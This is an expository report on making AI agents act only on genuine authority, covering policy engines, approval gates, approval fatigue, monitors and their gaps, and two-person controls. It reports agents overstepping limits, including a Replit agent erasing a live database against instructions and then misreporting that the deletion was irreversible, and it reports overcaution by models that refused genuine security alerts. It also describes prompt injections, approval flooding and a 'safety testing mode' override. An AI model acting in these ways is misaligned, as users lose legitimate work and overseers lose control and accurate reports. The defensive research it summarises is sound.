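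Li and colleagues note that NIST has extended its zero trust guidance to cloud software, with more emphasis on giving programs their own identities and on checks between services. An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than the employee it works for, and its actions appear separately in the logs. But Li and colleagues also stress that an agent with a valid identity may be following an attacker's instructions. Similarly, Zhu and Wang point out that a valid access token doesn't show that the current user asked for this particular action.

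### Who writes the policy

All of these systems enforce whatever policy they are given, so much depends on who writes it. People can write policies by hand, but the work is slow. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) had to write policies for three agents that Progent's release did not cover before it could compare the two systems. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that handwritten policies are error-prone and that Progent's automatic policy updates can be vulnerable because they rely on prompts. It recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate the updates.

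One sensible approach is to have people write the few rules that must always hold and let software fill in the rest. With Progent, for example, a company can set a permanent rule that no agent may change a supplier's bank details, and neither an employee nor a model can override it with a task-specific rule.

A policy is easy to overrate when the people who wrote it also grade it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) first tested a policy built from the same labels that decided which actions counted as unsafe, so a perfect score was guaranteed. The researchers then wrote a second policy without looking at the labels, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote both policies and acknowledges that it could have made the same mistakes in each.

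The effect of a gap in a policy depends on the policy's default. Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions, so a missing rule stops legitimate work and users report it. AEGIS doesn't treat an action as a violation unless the profile restricts it, so a gap may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Leong's monitor had such a gap. It checked a fixed list of dangerous tools, and one model tried to call a code-execution tool that wasn't on the list. The tool did nothing in the test, but on a real system it might have deleted files without the monitor checking the call.

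The records that a policy relies on also need protection, as a bank's list of trusted payees does. Ali and colleagues also expect attackers to learn from refusals. An agent under a thief's influence could read in a refusal that a destination is not in the directory, then ask someone to add it.

### The cost of refusing legitimate work

A monitor could stop every attack by refusing everything, and one of Leong's tests came close to this. With all protections on, the success rate of attacks fell from 18.5% to zero, but the system also blocked every harmless request from a user or tool that needed special permission.

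Some legitimate tasks inherently conflict with the rules. In the AgentDojo test by Ali and colleagues, the gateway would have interfered with six of 97 ordinary tasks. Five of them asked the agent to invite someone whose email address it had to find on a web page, where an attacker might also plant one. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper on a programming language for agents, found that some kinds of task require weaker protection. Programmers using the language must write each exception explicitly, so a reviewer can at least find them all.

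How strict the gateway should be depends on how rare fraud is. In the larger test by Ali and colleagues, the gateway refused 4.7% of legitimate requests at its normal setting. A stricter setting stopped another 8.4% of the attacks but refused another 13.9% of the legitimate requests. Attacks outnumbered legitimate requests two to one in that test. If a company instead received one forged request for every 1,000 genuine ones, the stricter setting would refuse about 1,650 more genuine requests for each additional fraud it stopped. If a fraud costs $48,000, the stricter setting pays off only if each needless refusal costs the company less than about $29.

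A refusal could easily cost more than that if an employee has to find the manager, explain the problem and restart the agent. It would be cheaper for the monitor to hold the payment and ask someone to approve it.

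## Human approval gates for AI actions

An approval gate holds an agent's proposed action until a person decides whether to allow it. The gate helps only if the person judges the exact action that the software then carries out, and ensuring this takes several steps.

### One payment through the gate

Suppose the agent wants to pay invoice 1182 to the new account in the thief's email. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, sets out most of a sound gate, and Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, add rules for what the approver sees. Together they give the following steps:

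1. The agent prepares one exact action, a payment of $48,000 to a stated account, but cannot carry it out. If the manager approved a goal instead, such as "deal with today's invoices", the agent would choose the accounts and amounts afterwards.
2. The gate, which is ordinary software outside the model, writes the action in a fixed form and computes its digest. Without a digest or an exact copy, the gate would have nothing to compare a later action with.
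3. The gate shows the manager the amount, account and invoice on a screen that the agent cannot write to. It takes these details from the prepared action. If the agent wrote the text, the manager would approve a description that might not match the payment. If the manager answered in a chat where the agent can also post, a hijacked agent could supply the "yes" itself.
4. The manager approves, and the gate records the digest, the manager's authenticated identity, an expiry time and a unique number. Without the digest, the approval could release a different payment, which is the problem that dynamic linking solves for banks. The expiry time and number prevent late or repeated use, as they do in a signed order.
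5. Immediately before paying, the gate compares the digests and checks that the facts behind the decision still hold. If anything has changed, it asks for a new approval. Without this step, it could pay an invoice that a colleague settled while the request was waiting.
6. The gate makes the payment and saves a receipt showing who approved it and what happened. Otherwise the company has only the agent's own report.

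An agent's report can be badly wrong. In July 2025, according to UT Austin, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the deletion was irreversible, but the data was restored. The user's instruction was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had working credentials for the live database.

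If nobody answers an approval request, the payment has to wait, because a missing answer doesn't count as approval. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes one way to shorten the delay. An approval service signs a short-lived, single-use pass for an exact action before the software needs it, and the gate still repeats the final check when the action runs.

Many existing gates lack some of these steps. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. They were able to test eight of them for whether an action could change after someone had approved it, and in four it could. Researchers have also demonstrated approval displays that mislead the person reading them.

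Generating the approval display from the action itself seems to help a great deal. When Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers, this kind of display raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the size of the effect on a human manager is unknown. Moving the approval to a separate phone brought no measurable improvement in these tests, though it should matter when an attacker controls the computer that shows the request.

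As with dynamic linking, an accurate display doesn't help a manager who believes that the thief's account is the supplier's. The request should therefore show that the account is new and include the result of a callback to the supplier.

### Which actions should wait

UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them:

| Type of action | Examples | Usual control |
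|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching files, inspecting logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a working copy, running tests | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Shared and reversible | Creating a draft that colleagues can see | Automatic, with a notice to them |
| External and consequential | Sending an email, publishing grades | One person approves the exact action |
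| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people approve, or staff use an emergency procedure |

The clerk's payment belongs in one of the last two rows because money is hard to recover from a thief. Cost also matters. A limit should cover the total as well as each payment, or an agent could spend $48,000 in small amounts without asking anyone for approval.

The risk of adding a recipient or widening permissions is easy to underrate because the damage comes later, as when a thief's account is added to a bank's list of trusted payees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and screening software stopped it.

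*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each action in a fixed order. Rules first block actions that are never acceptable, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The rules can run as code outside the model, like the policies in Progent.

Most commercial agents combine several controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit which files or services it could reach, and 14 let users write rules. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as placing an order. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file. Since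 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic changed the default partly because its users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge. Many had also arranged to see fewer prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

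To test reviewers directly, Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although people who get through 50 prompts may also be faster and less careful to begin with. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because even fresh testers missed more than four in five. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and might have read more carefully at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can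 run without interruption.

Evidence from real work covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

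Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates: reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, had too much to review, or started approving by habit. They favour habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code needs fewer comments too, and the agents received updates during the study. Separating the explanations would require counting the defects in the changes that reviewers approved.

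A hijacked agent can also flood its approver with requests, as in authentication fatigue attacks on people logging in. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven frameworks for this, and none limited the number of requests during a run. Their own gate merges duplicates, caps the number of pending requests and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

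### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can read an entire request and still miss a problem that arose in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

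Hossain and colleagues tested four ways to present such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, 20 for each display, and gave each person 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the display contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
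| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoice request, the last display showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the rule.

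Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Stating the consequence worked better than showing the log by about eight percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from 20 points better to four points worse. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests with either display. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long over each decision as people who saw only a short description.

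Other user studies have found that people struggle to follow what an agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people reading a long log of an agent's steps missed small errors with important effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they had to watch the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time, and some missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

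### Fewer prompts, chosen by software

If people approve too readily because they see too many prompts, a natural remedy is to ask less often and only about actions that matter. For example, if a company pays 400 invoices a month and four of them list a new account, a manager asked to approve only those four could check them properly instead of glancing at all 400.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether fewer approval prompts lead to better decisions. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third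 group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not make people better at blocking unrequested actions. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

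The study also counts as failures some actions that people may have wanted. About 90% of those who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, although nobody had asked for the call. The results therefore show how strictly people hold an agent to its original task rather than how well they spot a forged order. Still, about half of the rule-writers who saw a request to announce publicly that the user was travelling approved it.

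The evidence for screening is stronger when software blocks actions itself. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and human testers refused only six of them. Having a person check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic's other comparisons are less conclusive. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve manually may do different work. In an outside test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence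 about what the screening adds.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person then asked to approve an action ought to see the blocked ones too.

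A fixed rule that holds every payment to a new account until a callback confirms it would stop the clerk's payment. A classifier for dangerous commands might not, because paying suppliers is the agent's job.

### How "unverified" gets lost

When another model does the screening, it often reads a summary instead of the original messages. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the claim that someone authorized an action but leaves out that nobody verified it.

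Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable with proper authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to company data. One version of the accompanying note said that a planning agent asserted the action was authorized, and marked this "unverified". Another said only "this action is authorized". Eleven models acted as checkers. Results for five of them show how much they differed:

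| Checker | Approval with no claim of authorization | With the claim marked "unverified" | With the marking and source removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Four of these checkers approved much more often without the warning. The warning had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B, whose approval rate rose from 4% to 99% even when the claim was openly unverified.

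An "unverified" warning can disappear without an attack on the system. Hu asked five models to shorten notes for an agent's memory, and they lost the meaning of "unverified" in 36% to 90% of cases. In a full chain, one model summarised the note, another compressed it for memory and a third decided whether to approve the action. Approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the checker.

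When a better summariser, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the summaries, some wording about verification survived in 98% of cases, but two checkers still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization as fact and mentioned at the end that verification was unavailable.

Telling checkers to accept only verified authorization had mixed results. It removed the effect of the missing label on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B but increased it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe requests even when the authorization was marked as verified. Most of the models were small. Larger ones may follow the instruction more reliably, but a company would have to test each model it uses.

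Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim. For the clerk's payment, a record might contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Digest of the proposed payment |
| Claim | The finance director approved this |
| Source of the claim | Incoming email |
| Status | Unverified |
| Verified by | Nobody |

Models could summarise the email in any way, but they would not have permission to edit the record. Only the approval software could change the status, after a manager's approval and any required callback. The gate would use ordinary code to read the status before paying. Hu's experiments show that text is an unreliable way to carry the status, but Hu did not build or test this alternative.

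### Two people for changes to the AI itself

A person who can edit an agent's system message has more power than one who can approve a payment, because an edit could affect every later decision. If someone added the sentence "The finance director now uses this address", nobody reviewing a single payment would see the change. A company can put such edits through the same approval gate, where a second person sees the exact old and new wording before approving it. Changes to the gate's rules need the same treatment.

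AI developers already require two people for some of their most sensitive operations. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's controls on access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person. The permission expires automatically. Stealing one employee's account should therefore not be enough to reach the weights.

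Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps with routine reviews, which saves time but may let one model's blind spot affect many decisions. The security standard behind these measures is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. It also excludes state-sponsored attackers who specifically target the company.

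Some researchers want to extend shared control to governments and the heads of AI companies. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or report it. If obedient AI systems replace them, a leader may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

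The paper proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Companies would require everyone, including senior executives, to get more than one person's permission before using models without safeguards.

Forethought also worries that someone could train a model with a secret loyalty, a hidden goal of serving a particular person. It suggests dividing the work so that one team writes the rules for the model's behaviour, another turns them into training data and a third trains the model. Several people would review the code. After training, the company would store a hash of the weights in several safe places, so that staff could later check whether anyone had altered the weights.

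These controls would slow work down. Researchers frequently retrain models for experiments, and any retraining could remove safeguards, so a strict rule might require a second signature many times a day. Forethought acknowledges that burdensome precautions are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to abolish. In a military emergency, waiting for several officials could lead to deaths. Letting any two members of a larger group approve an action would shorten the wait, and officials could approve narrow defensive actions in advance, but broad advance approval would concentrate much of the power the rule was meant to divide.

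Collusion is harder to prevent. Forethought concedes that two people could conspire to write and approve code that gives a model a secret loyalty. It argues that the rules would still deter people who might seize an easy opportunity but would not recruit an accomplice. It also argues that a leader who tried to abolish the rules would face resistance from others with something to lose. If a leader can appoint and dismiss all the approvers, requiring five signatures may add little to requiring one. For a single national AI project, Forethought suggests that the legislature could confirm and remove senior officials, and perhaps approve the most important decisions itself.

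## What verification settles and what the model must still judge

A company that combines signed orders, permission checks and approval gates can refuse most impostors even if its agent believes every email it reads. The model then doesn't have to detect forged orders itself, but it must still judge authority when a thief has tricked the director into giving a genuine order, or when a payment breaks no rule but nobody wanted it.

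### The case for relieving the model

A model can't tell the finance director's email from a forgery with the same words, however well developers train it. Software can distinguish them by checking the digital signature, and its result doesn't depend on any argument the sender makes.

Abbas and Xu, who saw chat assistants "verify" someone posing as a developer, conclude that only evidence from outside the conversation, such as a login or a key check, may change the system's record of who the user is. Under this rule, a model can be wrong about who is speaking without doing much damage. For example, it could mistake a thief for the finance director but would still be unable to pay him.

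Software can also remove forged text before the model reads it. Leong simulated this in prepared conversations with 37 models by replacing unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed. The replacement reduced the average rate at which models attempted the attacker's deletion from 45.2% to 2.5%. When the attacker had planted a false memory record or a false tool result, none of the models attempted the deletion after the replacement, and none had to recognise a forgery. The test used only 44 distinct prompts, so results might differ for other attacks.

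The notation of Lampson and colleagues makes it clear how much of the decision the software has taken over. Suppose the director, D, uses key K to sign an order for *pay*, the $48,000 payment. The gate can then reason as follows:

1. K says *pay*, because the signature matches K.
2. K speaks for D, because the company's records list K as the director's key.
3. Therefore D says *pay*.
4. D controls *pay*, because the company's policy lets the director order this payment.
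5. Therefore *pay*, meaning that the payment may go ahead.

"D says *pay*" is derived from the signature, and the policy supplies "D controls *pay*". Ordinary code can check every line of the proof and then compare the agent's proposed payment with the order, as in the system that Weng and colleagues built. The model contributes nothing to the proof, so nobody can corrupt it by persuading the model.

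But the code takes lines 2 and 4 from the company's records, which can be out of date or badly written. The conclusion also does not establish whether the director understood the order, gave it honestly or would still want it carried out today.

### Six versions of the supplier payment

These gaps matter in some frauds and not in others:

| What happens | State of the proof | What can stop the payment | What someone must still judge |
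|---|---|---|---|
| A thief forges the director's order | Line 1 fails | The signature check | Nothing |
| A thief signs with the director's stolen key | Line 2 is false, but the records don't show it yet | Withdrawing the key, a fixed list of payees, a second signer | Whether the order is odd enough to query |
| The director believes the thief's email and signs | Every line holds | A callback to the supplier | Whether the person who answers is reliable |
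| The director signs a payment to an accomplice | Every line holds | A second approver with separate evidence, or an audit | Whether the invoice is honest |
| The director signs an order to "follow the instructions in this email", and the email is hostile | Every line holds for the order to follow the email | Limits on payees and amounts that no email can change | Which of the email's instructions the director meant |
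| The agent makes a permitted payment that nobody intended | Every line holds | Narrower permits, or a delay before the money moves | What the manager wanted |

A thief with a stolen key can pass the signature check until someone notices the theft. A fixed list of payees still helps, because the thief can only order payments to the supplier's account on file and so has little to gain.

A payment policy can still protect the company when the director has been deceived and the order is genuine in every respect. The director decides whether the company pays, but the supplier is the authority on which account is its own. The policy can therefore require both "D says *pay*" and "the supplier says *this is our account*" before the money is released. A callback to the supplier provides the second statement, and the agent doesn't have to suspect anything.

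This works only if the second source is honest. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose changes to computer infrastructure and a separate program carries them out. The system rejects unsigned evidence, but the paper acknowledges that an attacker who controls an authorized source could still sign false evidence. In the clerk's case, a corrupt employee at the supplier could confirm the thief's account.

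Identity checks don't protect a company against a dishonest director, so it must rely on its accounting controls. An agent that reads every invoice might notice that a new supplier is registered at the director's home address. OpenAI wants its models to push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, but not to enforce the law or report people on their own initiative. If the agent raises the matter only with the person who gave the order, it will warn the fraudster. The company could avoid this by instructing the agent in advance to send such observations to an auditor.

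The director's signature on the order to follow an email makes matters worse, because the order gives the email authority it would otherwise lack. In the notation, the director has said that the email speaks for the director. By the handoff rule, any statement in the email now counts as the director's own, including a request to pay the thief.

OpenAI relies on the model's judgment here. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should draft the summary and ask whether the user really wants the rest. A gate could block the forwarding, but it would need a separate rule for every other instruction an email might contain. The director may well want the agent to follow some of them, such as a request to quote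 a purchase number.

Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding open-ended assistants from their guarantee. They suggest that these assistants could sign each step as they take it, which would let an auditor reconstruct what happened but wouldn't establish that anyone had wanted the step.

An unintended payment can happen without a thief. Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear today's invoices, and its permit allows payments of up to $50,000 to any supplier on file. The agent pays a $48,000 invoice for a machine that arrived damaged, although the manager had meant to withhold payment. The gate cannot determine whether a permitted action is what the entitled person wanted, a question Leong calls semantic authorization. Leong's tests of agents with valid permits showed that an attacker can exploit the same gap.

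Some models attempt harmful actions even without the attacker's text in their input. In one scenario of Leong's 37-model test, the software removed the planted text, leaving only a harmless history and a request to "proceed with the scheduled maintenance". GPT-4.1-mini still tried to delete files every time.

### Why nobody can check intent directly

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that no check can settle what a user wanted. Just before an action, a gate can check whether the action would follow the rules and whether it would do what the user had in mind. Software can do the first check and confirm the result later. If the gate predicts that a payment will stay within budget, the bank statement will show whether it did. No record can confirm a prediction about intent in this way, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind.

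Asking the manager afterwards gives only rough evidence. People judge a decision partly by how it turned out, so a manager may endorse a lucky guess or blame the agent for following a bad order exactly. Bhatia and Neuman add that users' acceptance of a result shows what they will tolerate, which may differ from what they asked for.

They therefore object to calling intent "verified". Their example is Verifiable Intent, the payment standard from Mastercard and Google. They consider its cryptography sound and note that it isn't presented as enforcing a customer's open-ended wishes, but they worry that the name will lead auditors and customers to think it enforces them. They want systems to report two results: a pass or fail for the rules, and an estimate of intent with its uncertainty stated. For the damaged machine, the agent might report that the payment is within its limits and give 80%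 confidence that the manager wants it made.

Some researchers reach a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. Bhatia and Neuman cite this argument but don't depend on it. That seems wise, because a gate only has to evaluate one proposed payment at a time, not predict everything an agent might do.

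Their argument is most convincing for vague orders. If the manager never thought about damaged goods, there may have been no definite wish to discover. The argument is weaker for theft, because no director wants $48,000 to go to a thief, and a company can partly check its agent's estimates against the payments that people later dispute. A company can also ask for a more exact order. If a manager reads the request "pay $48,000 for invoice 1182" before approving it, part of the question about intent becomes a question about rules.

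Estimates of intent are also hard to share between companies. Suppose the clerk's agent tells a supplier's agent that it is 90% sure the manager wants a certain change. The supplier's agent can trust the number or try to re-estimate it without having seen the conversation behind it. It could ask for the conversation, but sharing that might reveal the clerk's company's private business. Bhatia and Neuman think a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it naively, because it looks like data that someone has checked. They recommend sending a summary of the evidence with the score, or leaving the score out. They don't know whether a summary can be useful without revealing too much.

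### Deciding when to ask

If intent can only be estimated, the system needs some point at which it stops and asks a person. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is unwanted, *L* the loss if it goes through, *d* the chance that the person asked will catch the problem, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a question takes $20 worth of someone's time, and that person catches half of the unwanted payments. If the full $48,000 would be lost, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,200. If the bank could recover all but $200, the agent should ask only when *p* is above 1 in 5.

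Whether a payment can be reversed therefore greatly affects when to ask. Bhatia and Neuman want reversibility to be the main basis for the threshold, not just one factor among several. The formula suggests a small correction, which is to base the threshold on the size of the loss that would remain after any recovery. A $5 payment isn't worth a $20 question even if nobody can get the money back.

Finding *p* is much harder. To test whether an agent's "1 in 1,200" is accurate, a company would need to know whether people had wanted each of many thousands of payments, and Bhatia and Neuman argue that it can't know this for certain. Approval fatigue also lowers *d* as the number of questions grows. They write that a threshold set only to avoid the machine's mistakes "quietly manufactures human error".

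Two decades earlier, Neuman had helped design ATNAC, a system that kept a suspicion score for each party it dealt with. If someone presented bad credentials or seemed to be probing for information, the score rose and ATNAC demanded more credentials. This can help against a stranger with a forged credential, but not with a genuine manager who has forgotten about a damaged machine, because more proof of identity wouldn't reveal the mistake.

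OpenAI tries to settle as much as possible before the work begins. The user and the model agree on which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes flights, a hotel area, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, then asks once for confirmation. OpenAI recommends recording such limits in a structured form so that the platform can enforce them, and including an expiry time, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. It also warns against limits so tight that users confirm everything out of habit.

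The model must still use judgment within those limits. OpenAI tells the model to take special care when an instruction seems at odds with what the user is trying to do, or when the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not". A signature would not catch such a mistake, because the user would have signed the order with the mistake in it.

Simple rules can catch many unusual orders without a model's judgment. A rule can hold every payment to a new account, and a count of orders would have flagged the sudden burst from Bangladesh Bank. A model is more useful for oddities that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as an invoice for clearing snow in July. The safest arrangement is probably to let the model place a hold on a payment but never release one, so that a thief who deceives it still can't get a payment past the other checks.

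### When a correct refusal does harm

Holding or refusing a payment is not always the safe choice. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an agent to rent an apartment. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed, and to send only the documents the application requires. After the agent pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, and a monitor outside the model correctly stops the process. The user's data is safe, but the user loses the deposit and receives only an error message.

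A person in the same position could have argued with the agency or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that choice before it gives up, and to explain what it has completed, what is still pending and what the user will lose by stopping. They say they don't know how this should work if the user is asleep or the task has passed through too many agents for anyone to follow.

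For steps that can be undone, they propose including the remedy in the permit. The idea comes from sagas, a 1987 database technique that pairs each step of a long process with an action that reverses it. A permit to reserve money, for example, would also authorize releasing that money if a later step failed. Existing agent systems that use sagas keep the remedies in the overall plan, which another company's agent may never see, but that agent would receive a remedy included in its permit. This kind of remedy cannot recover a forfeited deposit.

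If a failed step is very easy to undo, developers may also become careless, letting agents guess more often and ask less. Bhatia and Neuman would count every reversal against the agent that caused it, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. They have not measured whether easy reversal makes developers careless, and researchers still debate how far safety improvements in other fields lead people to take more risks.

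### When an impostor controls the verifier

Proof that the director ordered a payment is worthless if a thief controls the software that checks it. A thief who takes over the computer running the agent can write the company's instructions, label a forged order "signature valid", invent the supplier's answer to a callback, and alter the model's output before it reaches the payment system. The model can't discover this by thinking carefully, because everything it could examine arrives through the same computer.

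Designers of verification systems often deal with this by assuming that some components are secure. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a prototype for agents that manage computer networks. It assumes that the gate and the software that keeps its records are trustworthy, and acknowledges that an attacker who controlled either could bypass the checks. *TrustMee* (2026) concerns remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a report on the software it is running so that others can decide whether to trust it. The design assumes that an attacker may control the operating system of the computer that sends the report, but can't make the hardware sign a false report or take over the computer that checks it.

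*VET Your Agent* (2025) treats the host as the main threat. A malicious host may replace the model, tamper with its inputs, invent outputs or reveal only selected results. A verifier outside the host compares the agent's output with a document describing the agent's intended setup. This could help a supplier decide whether to believe a message from a company's agent, but it still requires the verifier to follow the procedure and some other outside components to work correctly.

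All of these designs still require trusting something, but a company can make sure that one break-in isn't enough to defeat its checks. If the bank holds its own copy of the director's public key and checks each order itself, a thief who controls the agent's computer still can't forge one. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* also recommends isolating the enforcement software, protecting its logs and observing critical facts independently, although it did not test these measures. Such measures would add little if one administrator's password opened every system.

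The model itself can contribute only by following rules that apply no matter who is asking, such as OpenAI's root rules. If someone uses a system message to announce a "safety testing mode" and tell the model to ignore all safety policies, the model should keep following its root rules. It would therefore still refuse some requests from an impostor who controlled the system message, unless he could also replace the model. But these rules are mostly meant to prevent severe harm, and a model should not refuse everyone who asks it to pay a supplier's invoice.

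### The risks of giving models more judgment

Training models to be more suspicious of their instructions is one response if verification can fail, but *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found that suspicion can also lead models to reject genuine orders. In the study, seven models administered a simulated computer system. While working, the models received a security alert that told them to abandon their task and included a code, ALPHA-7, that the system message had mentioned. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast showed no such resistance.

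GPT-5.2 called the alert unverified and asked for a signed message, which the system could not provide. Claude argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as a user message, and that someone could have copied the code from the system message. The researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation, so no genuine alert could have met Claude's standard.

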